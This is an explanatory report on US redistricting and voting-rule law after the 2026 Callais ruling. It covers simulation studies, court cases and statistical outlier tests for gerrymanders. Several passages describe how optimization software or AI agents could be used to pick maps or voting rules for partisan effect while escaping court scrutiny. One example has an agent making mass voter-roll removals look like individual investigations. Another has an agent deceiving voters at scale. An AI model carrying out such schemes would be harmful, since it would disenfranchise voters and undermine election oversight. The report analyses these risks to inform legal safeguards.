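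Protecting incumbents may prove as strong a defence of a map as partisan aims. In *Bang, Bang, Bang*, Karlan (2026) argues that minority voters who have never elected a representative now have little prospect of doing so, because any new opportunity district would unseat an incumbent. Karlan, a Stanford law professor, is a sharp critic of the ruling, but her conclusion follows from Alito's treatment of Letlow's seat.

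### The first application, in Alabama

An Alabama case soon tested how strong an inference of intentional discrimination the Court would require. After losing in 2023, the state had adopted another map with one majority-Black district. Following an 11-day trial, a three-judge court found that legislators had intentionally weakened Black votes, and in May 2026 it reached the same conclusion in light of *Callais*. On June 2, the Supreme Court put that ruling on hold in *Allen v. Milligan* (2026), with three justices dissenting.

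The majority held that the judges should have presumed legislators acted in good faith. It also held that the plaintiffs' map did not do "just as well" as the state's at keeping the Gulf Coast together or keeping two incumbents in separate districts. Neither aim is openly partisan, so a state may be able to defeat a Section 2 claim without admitting to a gerrymander. The order is preliminary, and the Court could rule differently after a full appeal.

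*Supreme Court reinstates Republican-favored Alabama congressional districts* (Martin and Totenberg, 2026) reports that the order meant Alabama would vote in the midterms with six Republican-leaning districts and one Democratic-leaning one, instead of only five safe Republican seats. Alabama had already held its May primary when the order came. Votes for Congress in four districts did not count, and the state scheduled a new primary there for August. In November, Republicans failed to win the extra seat.

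### Simulating the loss of Section 2

Kenny, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Weakening the Voting Rights Act reduces minority representation and electoral competition*, estimated the effect of *Callais* on the whole House. They compared three sets of computer-drawn maps:

1. Nonpartisan maps that follow each state's rules and the old reading of Section 2.
2. Nonpartisan maps that follow the same state rules but ignore race.
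3. Gerrymanders that maximize one party's safe seats and ignore the old Section 2.

For the third set, Kenny and colleagues ran short-burst searches more than two dozen times per state and added some gerrymanders that people had drawn by hand and published online. The program drew maps to favor the party that controlled the state's government or, if control of the legislature was divided, the governor's party. A seat counted as safe if that party had at least 53% of the two-party vote in the 2024 presidential election. The researchers used Claude Opus 4.8 to help write code for running the simulations on a computing cluster, the kind of work for which the evidence on AI agents is strongest.

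A district counts here as a minority-opportunity district if it usually elects Democrats and more than 35% of its voting-age population is Hispanic or nonwhite. Ignoring race reduced the number of these districts by only about 1.9 nationally and gave Republicans about 1.1 more seats. Many minority voters live close together, so compact districts often keep them together without anyone intending it. Changes within states were larger but partly offset each other. Black voters fared worse in Alabama, Mississippi and Louisiana, but better in states such as Michigan, Washington and California, where race-blind maps sometimes produced districts that several minority groups could win together.

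Gerrymandering in every state eliminated far more minority-opportunity districts, about 13.1 compared with the race-blind maps. The study also reports a loss of 15.0 from "existing levels". That equals 13.1 plus the 1.9 that the race-blind maps already lose, so the baseline appears to be the maps that followed the old Section 2. Kenny and colleagues describe this loss as roughly half, but their appendix lists 146 Democratic-leaning opportunity districts on the 2024 maps and 137 on the gerrymandered ones, a fall of about 6%.

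The number of competitive seats fell by 24.0, but the study does not clearly state the baseline. The appendix, which counts districts between 45% and 55% Democratic, shows a larger drop from the 2024 maps. All its figures use 2024 presidential votes.

| Maps | Expected Republican seats | Democratic-leaning opportunity districts | Competitive districts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 elections | 230 | 146 | 91 |
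| Redraws for 2026, as of June 15 | 236 | 140 | 75 |
| Gerrymanders in all states | 226 | 137 | 59 |
| Gerrymanders only where one party controls the legislature | 233 | 137 | 65 |
| The same, without six states that have strong legal barriers | 239 | 129 | 67 |

The national partisan effect depends on which states gerrymander. If every state does, Democrats gain four seats compared with the 2024 maps, though Republicans keep a slight edge compared with the race-blind maps. If legal barriers stop states such as New York, New Jersey and Virginia from gerrymandering, Republicans gain nine seats. Minority voters lose opportunity districts in every scenario, including those where the parties' gains nearly cancel out.

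When every state gerrymanders, the number of Republican districts where minority residents exceed 35% of the voting-age population rises from 67 to 93. In Mississippi, the search produced four safe Republican seats, although each district was roughly 40% to 50% minority. The program was designed to find safe seats, and the loss of minority districts was a side effect.

Kenny and colleagues stress that these maps are not forecasts. Some states have declined to redraw, and others may fear lawsuits or want to protect incumbents. Their measure also cannot show whether minority voters' candidate would win the primary, and it leaves out districts below the 35% threshold where minority voters still have influence. The seat totals are especially uncertain, because a swing of just over three points would flip a 53% seat, and the median swing in North Carolina in 2026 was almost nine points.

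### Race-blind maps of Alabama

Ford and Spiwak (2026), in *Redistricting After Callais*, examined Alabama more closely for the Phoenix Center, a policy research group in Washington. They used sequential Monte Carlo to draw 100,000 maps from the state's compulsory criteria, without racial or voting data. Only two maps had a majority-Black district, and none had two such districts. In 69 maps, at least one district was 47% Black or more. When Ford and Spiwak added past votes to the maps, Democrats won one seat in 71.1% of them, two in 4.2% and none in 24.7%.

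They compared this ensemble with Alabama's three disputed maps, using the Black share of voting-age population in the two districts where it was highest.

| Map | Highest share | Second-highest share | Sum | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature, 2021 | 54.1% | 29.1% | 83.2 | 25.0 |
| Court's remedy, used in 2024 | 50.7% | 47.3% | 98.0 | 3.4 |
| Legislature, 2023, restored in 2026 | 50.7% | 39.9% | 90.6 | 10.8 |

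An unusually high sum suggests that the mapmakers built up Black voting strength, and an unusually large gap suggests that they packed Black voters into one district and cracked them in the other. The sum was above the 98th percentile of the race-blind maps for all three plans, but the gap was that extreme only for the 2021 plan. Ford and Spiwak conclude that all three maps used race in favour of Black voters in some respect, and that even the map the Court restored looks unconstitutional under *Callais*.

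The ensemble doesn't support that conclusion, because it shows that ordinary race-blind criteria rarely produce such districts, but not why somebody drew them. Sotomayor's dissent in the June case describes the court's remedy as a map drawn without any reference to race, yet that map has the most extreme sum of the three. Either race influenced it or its author followed nonracial criteria that the ensemble left out.

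Ford and Spiwak also ran a short-burst search to maximize the two Black shares, and it never reached the court's map. They take this as a sign of how hard someone must optimize on race to produce that map. But the map exists, so the result may only show that a search of 3,000 maps was too short or too restricted. They call their work exploratory and note that the results depend on choices such as a 1% population limit.

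In 2023 the Supreme Court doubted that such simulations were useful, because even two million maps are a tiny fraction of the possible ones. Ford and Spiwak rightly answer that a sample's precision depends on its size, not on the share of all maps it covers, which is why a poll of a thousand people can describe a nation. The more serious problem is deciding which rules the sampled maps should follow.

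### What each side's software now has to do

A party's mapmaker can now drop the program's requirement for a minimum number of minority-opportunity districts and score plans for partisan advantage first. The safest course is probably to leave out racial data and document the partisan aim, which is now a defence. In Alabama, a party might not need an extreme map. Ford and Spiwak found thousands of race-blind maps on which Republicans would probably win all seven seats, so a legislature could choose one that doesn't stand out from the ensemble. In their example of such a map, though, Democrats have 49% in one district, so a small swing toward them would flip the seat.

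Challengers have a harder search because their map must meet every lawful aim of the state as well as the state's map does, while giving minority voters more opportunity. They may not use race to find such a map, so they cannot run short bursts that score maps by their number of majority-Black districts, as Cannon and colleagues did. They can still have a program optimize for the state's aims, such as a number of Republican seats, and then check the racial makeup of the resulting maps.

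Each additional aim leaves fewer maps to choose from. If one sampled map in ten meets each of a state's five aims, and the aims are independent of one another, only one in 100,000 meets all five. Searches on real states sometimes miss better plans, so a challenger's failure to find a map does not prove that none exists, although Alito assumed that plaintiffs "can easily" find a suitable map if there is one. *Callais* does not require a state to record its aims before it draws the map. Unless judges insist on evidence that the aims guided the drawing, a legislature could finish its map and then look for aims that it meets and no alternative would.

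The partisan defence is risky where state law forbids partisan maps. If Florida told a federal court that it had drawn a district to help Republicans, it would give evidence to anyone suing under the state constitution's ban on partisan intent.

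## Legal limits on ballots, voting rules and turnout work

Courts apply different legal tests to changes in mail-voting rules or ballot layout than to redistricting. Most of the tests for voting rules and ballots depend on how heavily a rule burdens voters or how soon the election is. The legislature's reason for choosing a rule seldom matters, so courts usually treat a rule that a program picked for its partisan effect like any other.

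### Burdens and state interests

The main constitutional test, called *Anderson-Burdick*, comes from two Supreme Court cases. In *Anderson v. Celebrezze* (1983), the Court struck down an early filing deadline that kept an independent presidential candidate off Ohio's ballot. In *Burdick v. Takushi* (1992), it upheld Hawaii's ban on write-in votes. Judges first decide how severely a rule burdens voters. If the burden is severe, the state must show that it drew the rule narrowly to serve a compelling interest. If the burden is light and falls on everyone alike, an ordinary reason such as preventing confusion is usually enough.

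The election law scholar Hasen (2024) argues in *The Stagnation, Retrogression, and Potential Pro-Voter Transformation of U.S. Election Law* that this test favours states because they can usually assert an interest without proving it, while voters need substantial evidence of the burden. In *Crawford v. Marion County Election Board* (2008), for example, the Supreme Court upheld Indiana's photo identification law although the record contained no case of voter impersonation at the polls there. Every Republican legislator voted for the law and every Democrat voted against it. The lead opinion accepted that party advantage may have played a significant role, but held that this did not matter if the law also had valid neutral justifications. The same reasoning would protect a rule that legislators adopted because software predicted it would win them votes, if the rule also had such justifications.

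A dispute over Pennsylvania's mail ballots could weaken the test further. State law requires officials to throw out mail ballots that lack a handwritten date on the outer envelope. *Supreme Court asks Trump administration views on Pennsylvania mail-in ballot dispute* (Chung, 2026) reports that critics say this disqualifies thousands of valid ballots, while supporters say it helps combat fraud. A federal appeals court struck down the requirement in August 2025. The Republican National Committee's *RNC v. Eakin Cert Petition* objects that the judges did so after finding that the requirement imposed at most a minimal burden.

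According to SCOTUSblog's *Republican National Committee v. Eakin*, the petition also raises the question of whether to measure a burden by the effort of complying with a rule or by the consequence of not complying. Writing a date takes a few seconds, but a voter who forgets loses the whole ballot. If courts considered only the effort, a legislature could require whichever paperwork step its opponents' supporters most often get wrong, and the burden would still look trivial.

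The Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae* urges the Supreme Court to take the case and hold that *Anderson-Burdick* does not cover nondiscriminatory rules on the time, place or manner of casting ballots. Such rules would then face only rational-basis review, under which a state needs a conceivable legitimate reason for the rule.

The Civil Rights Act of 1964 would still bar officials from denying anyone the vote over a mistake on a registration form if the mistake is irrelevant to whether the person is qualified. In March 2026, the Eighth Circuit upheld an order blocking an Arkansas rule that required a handwritten signature on registration applications. State courts can also protect voters more than the federal constitution requires, as the State Democracy Research Initiative's *State Constitutional Standards for Adjudicating Challenges to Restrictive Voting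 Laws* explains, but they do not always do so. In 2026, Wyoming's Supreme Court used a similar balancing test to uphold a 96-day deadline for choosing a party before a primary.

### Section 2 after *Brnovich*

In *Brnovich v. Democratic National Committee* (2021), the Supreme Court voted 6–3 to uphold Arizona's refusal to count ballots cast in the wrong precinct and its limits on who may collect mail ballots. The Court also listed five considerations for judging whether a voting rule violates Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act.

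| Consideration | Effect on a rule chosen by a search |
|---|---|
| Size of the burden | The ordinary inconvenience of voting is not enough, so small changes are safest |
| Departure from common practice in 1982 | Favours cuts to early and mail voting, which few states offered widely then |
| Size of the racial gap | A small absolute gap counts for little |
| Other ways to vote | Other options can make up for the burden of one rule |
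| Strength of the state's interest | A state may guard against fraud before any has occurred |

In 2016, slightly more than 1% of Arizona's Black, Hispanic and Native American Election Day voters voted in the wrong precinct, compared with about 0.5% of other Election Day voters. But the Court stressed that the rule worked for at least 98% of voters in every group.

That reasoning favors a package of small rules. Suppose ten rules each stop a different 0.3% of voters from casting a valid ballot. Each rule works for 99.7% of voters, but together they stop 3%. If 60% of them support the same party, that party loses a net 6,000 votes per million voters. Most real rules have much smaller measured effects, but the example shows how a court could approve every rule in a package that would decide a close race.

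Judges can choose to consider the combined burden of several voting rules. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor warned in *Clingman v. Beaver* (2005) that regulations that seem defensible one at a time may severely restrict participation in combination. But plaintiffs usually challenge particular rules, and courts weigh each one against its own justification. The fourth *Brnovich* consideration covers the whole voting system, though courts use it mainly to count the other ways to vote that make a single rule less burdensome.

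*Callais* may have narrowed Section 2 further. The case concerned district maps, but the Court based its requirement of a strong inference of intentional discrimination on the Fifteenth Amendment and on wording that also governs voting rules. It is also unclear who can sue under Section 2. Hasen notes that the Eighth Circuit held in 2023 that private parties cannot.

### The North Carolina package

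Courts have sometimes judged a package of voting changes as a whole when plaintiffs alleged intentional discrimination. The day after *Shelby County* ended preclearance in parts of North Carolina, a Republican leader in the legislature announced a broad election bill. Legislators had requested data on how voters of each race used particular voting practices. Their 2013 law required photo identification, cut early voting from 17 days to 10, and ended same-day registration, out-of-precinct voting and the preregistration of teenagers. Black voters relied more than white voters on the options it cut or ended. In 2012, for instance, 64% of Black voters and 49% of white voters voted early.

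The trial judge upheld the law, but the Fourth Circuit reversed in *North Carolina State Conference of the NAACP v. McCrory* (2016). It said the judge had "missed the forest in carefully surveying the many trees" and that the law targeted Black voters "with almost surgical precision". The court held that singling out a race because of how its members vote is intentional discrimination, even if legislators only wanted to help their party.

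The ruling shows that a court can consider the combined effect of small burdens, but the plaintiffs had unusually good evidence, and later rulings have favored the states. In 2020 the Fourth Circuit let North Carolina enforce a newer voter identification law, finding that a judge had wrongly held the 2013 legislature's motives against a later one. In 2023 the Eleventh Circuit reversed most of a ruling that Florida had passed a package of voting restrictions with discriminatory intent.

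Software could strengthen or weaken such evidence. If legislators gave a program racial data and asked it to choose among voting rules, its inputs and rejected options would provide a more detailed record than North Carolina's data request did. If they gave it only party data, it might choose rules that mainly burden Black voters without anyone asking for that. Under *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), plaintiffs must show that legislators acted because of the effect on a group and not merely in spite of it.

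Plaintiffs also cannot simply attribute the program's aim to the legislators who voted for its proposal. In *Brnovich*, a lower court reasoned that sincere legislators were unwitting tools of a colleague with worse motives. The Supreme Court rejected that theory because legislators have a duty to use their own judgment. A program's aim would probably count for no more than a colleague's motives. Plaintiffs would need to prove what the legislators knew, but some federal appeals courts let state legislators withhold their internal communications.

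### The 90-day limit on removals

The National Voter Registration Act of 1993 requires officials in 44 states and Washington, D.C., to finish any program that systematically removes ineligible voters from the rolls at least 90 days before a federal election. This gives people removed by mistake time to fix the problem. During that period, officials can still remove people who have died or asked to leave the list and, in many states, people convicted of felonies (Lo, 2026, *A federal law bans late voter roll purges*).

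Federal law bars states from systematically removing voters from the rolls in the 90 days before a federal election. On the first day of that period in 2024, Virginia's governor ordered daily removals of people who had not verified their citizenship to the motor vehicle agency. The program removed eligible voters, and federal judges found that it probably broke the law. The Supreme Court let the program continue and did not explain why. Virginia settled the case in 2026, and a new governor ordered the state to respect the 90-day limit.

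Republican officials in Arizona and Ohio now argue that the limit does not protect noncitizens, who were never eligible, and that their removals are individualized, not systematic. The Department of Justice rejected the first argument in the Virginia case in October 2024, noting that states can remove noncitizens at any time after individual investigations. The Supreme Court heard the Arizona dispute, *RNC v. Mi Familia Vota*, on December 8, and conservative justices seemed open to the Republican position, according to News From The States' *Key US Supreme Court justices seem sympathetic to GOP arguments* (2026). Lo expects a decision in 2027.

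AI agents could make it harder to tell individualized removals from systematic ones. In *Arcia v. Florida Secretary of State* (2014), the Eleventh Circuit treated mass computer matching followed by mailed notices as plainly systematic. An agent could instead open a file on each of 3,000 flagged voters, search several databases and write a separate explanation for each. The result would look like 3,000 individual investigations, although one program had selected and judged every case. No court appears to have ruled on this. Because the limit is meant to protect eligible voters from late mistakes, the number of people affected and the error rate seem more relevant than whether each voter had a separate file.

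### Late changes and *Purcell*

Under the principle of *Purcell v. Gonzalez* (2006), federal courts should ordinarily not change a state's election rules shortly before an election, because the change may confuse voters. Hasen points out that this often lets a state violate voters' rights for one election before a federal court can step in. This would be a serious weakness if a party adopted a new rule for each election, because each new lawsuit would start from the beginning.

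The U.S. Supreme Court explained the principle more fully in *People Not Politicians v. Onder* (2026), a dispute over Missouri's new congressional map. In September 2026, after the state's highest court had blocked the map, lower federal courts twice ordered Missouri to use it anyway. The justices put the second set of orders on hold because officials had already mailed ballots with the old districts. They added that states may still make late changes themselves, within the limits of federal law. The principle helped Democrats here, but it generally protects whoever controls the state's procedures.

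A New Hampshire case tested whether the principle also covers court orders that don't change voting rules. A federal judge found that the secretary of state was misdescribing the state's new identification rules, including whether a student ID could help prove a voter's identity, and ordered corrections. In October, the U.S. Supreme Court suspended the order in *Scanlan v. Coalition for Open Democracy* (2026). Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson dissented, arguing that an order to describe the law correctly prevents confusion.

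### Florida's ballot order in court

A Florida lawsuit over the order of candidates on the ballot shows how hard it can be to challenge a small advantage. A 1951 law lists the candidates of the party that won the last election for governor first in every contest. By 2020 the law had put Democrats first in 20 general elections and Republicans first in 14, including the ten most recent. Three voters and six groups that support Democrats sued, according to the Eleventh Circuit's opinion in *Jacobson v. Florida Secretary of State* (2020).

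At trial, the Stanford professor Jon Krosnick estimated from past Florida elections that being listed first on the ballot was worth about five percentage points on average. Another expert, Paul Herrnson, said that ballot order also matters when voters accidentally mark the line next to the one they intended. In a contest with three or more names, the second candidate loses more votes this way than the first, because the second has a name on each side and the first has a name on only one. The state's expert, Michael Barber, said Krosnick's estimate was not valid.

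The trial judge accepted the five-point figure. He noted that many Florida races had smaller margins, found the state's justifications weak, and ruled the law unconstitutional under *Anderson-Burdick*. Florida could choose a replacement, such as rotation, a lottery or alphabetical order.

Five points is far more than the near-zero effect of ballot order that Ho and Imai found for major-party candidates in California's general elections. Florida's rule, like Wyoming's, makes this effect hard to separate from the leading party's popularity. Florida's elections are close enough that even a one-point effect could matter.

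The appeals court did not decide how large the effect was. By 2–1, it ordered the case dismissed because the plaintiffs had no standing, meaning the right to sue over a particular injury:

1. Two of the three voters never testified, and the third, Nancy Jacobson, had no trouble voting for the candidates she wanted. Seeing them lose is not a legal injury.
2. An average over many elections did not show that candidate order would affect any particular contest. The groups said they had to spend more in Florida but did not say what other work they gave up.
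3. The plaintiffs had sued the secretary of state, but 67 independent county supervisors arrange the ballots.

The majority also held that deciding who deserves first place on the ballot is a political question, as the Supreme Court had said of partisan gerrymandering in *Rucho*.

The second point matters most for optimization. Suppose a ballot rule raises a party's chance of winning each of 40 contests by 2.5 percentage points. On average, the party gains one seat, and if the contests are independent, it has about a 64% chance of gaining at least one. But nobody can show that any particular candidate will probably lose because of the rule. An optimizer would choose the rule for its average effect, and the court refused to accept that kind of evidence.

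Other courts have been more willing to hear ballot-order cases. Ballot Access News' *Eleventh Circuit Won’t Rehear Florida Democratic Party Lawsuit on Ballot Order* describes the decision as sharply at odds with 50 years of rulings elsewhere. The Fourth Circuit considered West Virginia's ballot-order law on its merits in 2021 and upheld it. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit revived a challenge to Arizona's law. New Hampshire's Supreme Court had already struck down a law that listed first the party that won the previous election. Miller argues that courts should require rotation at least in primaries, nonpartisan races and low-profile contests.

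### Rules on contacting voters

Turnout work faces fewer limits because urging people to vote is political speech. States also have limited power to restrict the use of voter data for this work. A federal appeals court ruled that the National Voter Registration Act overrides New Mexico's restrictions on using and sharing voter data, according to Justia's *Election Law Opinion Summaries*.

A Kansas law bars outside groups from mailing voters applications for mail ballots with some of the voter's details already filled in. In May 2026 the state defended the ban before a federal appeals court, where one judge suggested that filling in the blanks was only a small part of the groups' message (Bloomberg Law's *Kansas Ban on Prefilled Ballots Gets Appeals Court’s Second Look* (2026)). The case matters for AI-run campaigns because filling in forms for each voter is easy to automate.

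The main federal law on calls and texts, passed in 1991, requires callers to get consent before using an autodialer or an artificial or prerecorded voice to reach a mobile phone. The Federal Communications Commission ruled in 2024 that AI-generated voices count as artificial, but the Supreme Court held in 2025 that trial courts need not follow the commission's reading of the law. In 2021 the Supreme Court limited the definition of an autodialer to equipment that generates numbers at random or in sequence, so the consent rule usually doesn't cover software that texts people from a voter file.

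The Voting Rights Act bans anyone, official or not, from intimidating voters. In 2023 a federal judge found two activists liable for robocalls claiming that police and debt collectors would use the personal details of people who voted by mail.

Federal law on deception is weaker. Douglass Mackey posted messages in 2016 falsely telling Hillary Clinton's supporters that they could vote by text. A jury convicted him of conspiring to violate voting rights, but an appeals court overturned the conviction in 2025 because prosecutors had not proved that he joined a conspiracy. That offence requires at least two people, so one person directing an AI agent might not be guilty of it, even if the agent did the work of a large group.

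State prosecutors have had trouble too. In January 2024, the political consultant Steve Kramer sent New Hampshire voters calls in which an AI imitation of Joe Biden's voice urged them to save their votes for November. The Federal Communications Commission fined him $6 million, but a state jury acquitted him in 2025.

More than half of the states had passed laws on deceptive AI-made election media by the end of 2025. These laws face First Amendment challenges, and a federal judge struck down one of California's that year. Texas's highest criminal court had already struck down part of the state's election code aimed at dishonest campaigning, according to Justia. Narrow bans on lies about how to vote are probably safer from such challenges, since the Supreme Court said in *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018) that states may prohibit messages intended to mislead voters about voting procedures.

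Another California law, passed in 2018, makes it illegal to use a bot online to influence someone's vote while misleading them about whether it is human. Its definition of "online" covers websites and apps, so it may not apply to AI agents that contact voters by ordinary text message.

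## Detecting a map or rule chosen for its result

Several states ban maps drawn to favour a party, but a court can enforce such a ban only if it can tell why someone chose a map. Legislators rarely admit a forbidden aim, so experts look for signs of it in the map itself. Their main method is the *outlier test*, which compares the enacted plan with an ensemble:

1. An expert programs the state's rules into a sampler, leaves out all voting data, and draws thousands of plans.
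2. The expert adds up past votes in every district of every plan, including the enacted one.
3. The expert picks a statistic, such as the number of seats a party wins, and counts how many sampled plans favour the party at least as much as the enacted plan does.

If almost none do, either the mapmakers had a partisan aim or they followed some other goal that the sampler left out.

### The Utah ruling

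In 2018 Utah voters passed Proposition 4, which bans maps that "purposefully or unduly" favour a party and ranks neutral criteria, with keeping cities and counties whole near the top. Legislators repealed it in 2020, a court restored it in August 2025, and legislators then passed a new congressional map, Map C. Judge Dianna Gibson of Utah's Third Judicial District Court blocked that map in her *Ruling and Order* (2025).

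The political scientist Jowei Chen, an expert for the plaintiffs, drew 10,000 maps under Proposition 4's criteria. Utah's Democrats are concentrated in Salt Lake County, and 9,993 of the maps had one Democratic-leaning district, while Map C had none. Map C's least Republican district was 56.1% Republican, a higher share than the least Republican district had in 99.97% of Chen's maps, where it was usually between 42% and 46%. Map C also had an unusually low Republican share in one of its safe districts, because the mapmaker had moved Republicans out of them to outvote the Democrats around Salt Lake City.

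Sampling error is not a serious problem here, although *Towards stratified sampling for redistricting plans* (2026) describes rare events as a persistent challenge for ensembles. If Chen's maps were independent draws, finding seven in 10,000 implies a true rate of roughly 3 to 14 in 10,000, which is tiny at either end.

Gibson replaced Map C with one of Chen's 10,000 maps, slightly adjusted by another expert. A Republican challenge failed in February 2026 (JURIST, *Republican led Utah redistricting challenge fails, giving Democrats a 2026 edge*, 2026), so Utah voted that November in districts that a computer program had largely drawn.

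### Extreme maps that look fair

A simpler approach is to score each map for fairness and limit the score. The Utah Legislature's *S.B. 1011*, passed on the same day as Map C, required congressional maps to pass two tests of *partisan symmetry*, the idea that a map should treat both parties alike if their vote shares were reversed. The *partisan bias* test shifts the vote share in every district equally until the statewide vote is tied, then checks whether each party wins half the seats. The *mean-median difference* is the gap between a party's average district vote share and its share in the median district. The law allowed a gap of up to two points.

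These tests fail badly in a state as one-sided as Utah. Suppose Republicans have 64% of the vote in a state with four equal districts. The table compares two possible maps and gives the *efficiency gap*, which measures whether one party wastes more votes than the other by losing districts or winning them by too much.

| | Map with one Democratic district | Map with none |
|---|---|---|
| Republican share in each district | 43, 70, 71, 72% | 56, 57, 71, 72% |
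| Republican seats | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Republican seats after a 14-point shift to a tie | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Partisan bias | 25 points for Republicans | 0 |
| Mean-median difference | 6.5 points | 0 |
| Efficiency gap | 3 points for Democrats | 22 points for Republicans |

The map that gives Democrats no seats passes both symmetry tests, while the map that gives them one fails both. Only 11 of Chen's 10,000 maps passed the partisan bias test, and six of those gave Republicans all four seats. *Implementing partisan symmetry* (2020) had already shown that symmetry measures can identify the wrong party as the gerrymanderer. Gibson blocked the law as well as the map.

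The problem also arises outside one-sided states. In the earlier example of ten districts at 55%, the mean-median difference is zero even though the party wins every seat. In *Bounds and Bugs*, DeFord and Veomett (2025) tested the mean-median difference and partisan bias on 18 American maps and found that both can miss extreme seat counts. Expert witnesses and popular mapping websites use these measures, and a guide written for Michigan's redistricting commission recommended minimizing the mean-median difference.

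A mapmaker can also exploit such limits. Ratliff and colleagues ran short-burst searches with a fixed limit on each of four measures, such as an efficiency gap of at most 8 points either way. Each limit allowed maps with an extreme number of seats, and one map met all four limits at once. Comparing a map's efficiency gap with those of an ensemble of maps worked better than a fixed limit, but it revealed little more than counting seats would have.

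### How often a test catches a biased map

Clark, Glenn and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Power Analysis of a Statistical Test to Quantify Gerrymandering*, measured how often one outlier test detects gerrymandering. An earlier version of the test was used in the case that overturned Pennsylvania's congressional map in 2018. The test starts from the enacted plan and makes small random changes, moving one precinct at a time, rather than trying to sample every kind of map a state could have. If someone has carefully tuned the plan, it should become less biased almost as soon as the changes begin.

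The researchers used short bursts and a form of hill climbing to produce biased congressional maps of North Carolina. They tested samples of 100 maps, running 32 random walks of 200,000 steps from each map. The test flagged a map if, in enough of the walks, it was more biased than 99.9% of the maps visited.

| Measure of bias | Share of biased maps caught |
|---|---|
| Partisan Gini (average asymmetry over all possible vote shares) | 98% |
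| Efficiency gap | 76% |
| Mean-median difference | 62% |
| Number of safe seats | 10% |
| Partisan bias | 0.5% |

The test rarely flagged neutral maps. Its false-positive rate was 2% for the efficiency gap and zero for the other measures.

Clark and colleagues suggest that safe seats and partisan bias did poorly because they can take only a few values. Moving one precinct seldom changes a seat count, so most maps near an extreme map with ten safe seats also have ten. The test counts only plans with strictly less bias, so it misses the gerrymander when these maps tie. A full ensemble avoids this problem because it includes very different maps, which is why the seat count was informative in Utah.

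The detection rates would probably be lower for real gerrymanders. Clark and colleagues warn that their maps were much more biased than real ones, and they tested each map with the same measure they had used to bias it.

The probability that a map with a rare result is a gerrymander also depends on how common gerrymanders are. Suppose a test catches 76% of gerrymanders and wrongly flags 2% of other maps. If 30 of 100 maps are gerrymanders, the test flags about 23 of them and one or two other maps, so about 94% of the flagged maps are gerrymanders. If only five of the 100 are gerrymanders, about 67% of the flagged maps are.

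### Whose rules the sampler follows

The Utah Legislature's experts also used ensembles, and a map with four Republican districts looked typical in them. The Utah Legislature (2025) argued in its brief that it was the plaintiffs' maps that failed the ensemble analysis.

| Ensemble | Number of maps | Treatment of counties | Maps with four Republican districts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, for the plaintiffs | 10,000 | Three splits in every map, the fewest possible | 0.07% |
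| Sean Trende's main set, for the Legislature | 100,000 | Ignored the borders of several counties, including Salt Lake | 40% |
| Michael Barber, for the Legislature | 50,000 | Ignored the border of Salt Lake County | About half |
| ALARM Project, an academic group | 6,000 | Followed the law that had replaced Proposition 4 | 55% |

A sampler that can split Salt Lake County freely tends to mix the county's Democrats with Republicans from elsewhere, so each district resembles the state as a whole. Gibson relied on Chen's ensemble because it was the only one that followed Proposition 4's ranking.

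Trende, who had also drawn Map C, objected that Chen's maps were "too compact for what real people were thinking when they were drawing". The objection has some merit, because every map in Chen's ensemble split counties three times, while Map C split them four times. But Chen also compared Map C with just those of Trende's maps that had four or fewer county splits, and it still fell outside the middle 95%. The experts mainly disagreed about how strictly mapmakers had to follow county lines, which is a legal question that sampling maps can't settle.

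In *Parameter Effects in ReCom Ensembles*, Tapp, Proebsting and Ramsay (2025) examined how much such choices matter more generally by building 315 ensembles for congressional and legislative maps in seven states. They concluded that there is no such thing as "the ensemble" for a state, but changing the population limit had almost no effect on any score. The unequal populations that Gibson criticized in the Legislature's ensembles therefore probably mattered less than the county splits, although Utah was not one of the seven states.

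Other settings sometimes significantly changed partisan results, but not in a consistent direction. In Florida, Tapp and colleagues compared a standard ensemble with one that gave more weight to keeping counties whole. For the 17th most Republican of the 28 congressional districts, the share of maps with a Democratic vote share below a particular level differed by as much as 30 percentage points between the two. The choice of past elections can also matter, as McWhorter and DeFord (2025), in *Free Elections in the Free State*, found for symmetry measures in New Hampshire.

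Experts can reduce this problem by showing how their conclusions change with the settings. O'Sullivan and colleagues suggest building ensembles with a range of values or, where that is impractical, estimating the effect from a single ensemble. For ρ, which sets how much compactness counts, the formula given earlier implies

change in expected seats ≈ change in ρ × Cov(seats, log τ₁ + … + log τₖ)

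Cov is the covariance, which is positive if the more compact plans in the ensemble tend to give the party more seats. If the covariance is 0.4, raising ρ from 1 to 1.1 adds about 0.04 seats, too few to affect a verdict.

Samplers can also fail for technical reasons, such as repetition in Sequential Monte Carlo. *Repetition effects in a Sequential Monte Carlo sampler* (2024) gives the example of a run in which the most repeated district happens to divide Pittsburgh, which would make splitting the city look normal. Barber's 50,000 maps included only 14,668 different ones, and one appeared 113 times in a row. Some repetition is normal for this method, but it means the sample contains less information than its size suggests.

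For ReCom, the danger is a plan that stalls it. In the plans from *Adversarial Configurations for the ReCom Transition Function*, merging any two neighbouring districts creates large areas joined by a long corridor two precincts wide. To split the merged region evenly, both new districts must run side by side along the corridor. A random spanning tree usually contains links across the corridor, and these block the split. If each half of the corridor is m precincts long, the chance that a tree allows an even split is at most

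2 × (8/9)^(m/2)

for even m. This is about 0.6% when m is 100 and about one in nine billion when m is 400.

Nobody knows whether a sampler would ever reach such a plan from an ordinary starting point. These plans are moderately compact, so a compactness rule might not exclude them. Some newer samplers can escape them. An expert would probably notice a stuck sampler, because its ensemble would consist of copies of one plan. A sampler that moves freely between plans but follows the wrong rules is harder to spot.

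### How much advantage a test leaves

A mapmaker who knows that plans will be compared with a neutral ensemble can add that test to the optimizer's search as another constraint. This is an objection to Cannon and colleagues' confidence that such an ensemble would expose an optimizer's extreme plans.

Suppose an ensemble for a 14-seat state gives a party the following numbers of seats.

| Seats for the party | Share of sampled maps | Share with at least this many seats |
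|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10% | 100% |
| 7 | 45% | 90% |
| 8 | 35% | 45% |
| 9 | 8% | 10% |
| 10 | 1.8% | 2% |
| 11 | 0.2% | 0.2% |

The sampled neutral maps give the party about 7.5 seats on average. If a court strikes down any map that gives the party a seat total matched or exceeded in fewer than 5% of sampled maps, the party can safely take nine seats, or ten if the threshold is 1%. Either threshold rules out an eleventh seat, but the party still gets 1.5 to 2.5 more seats than it would under an average neutral map.

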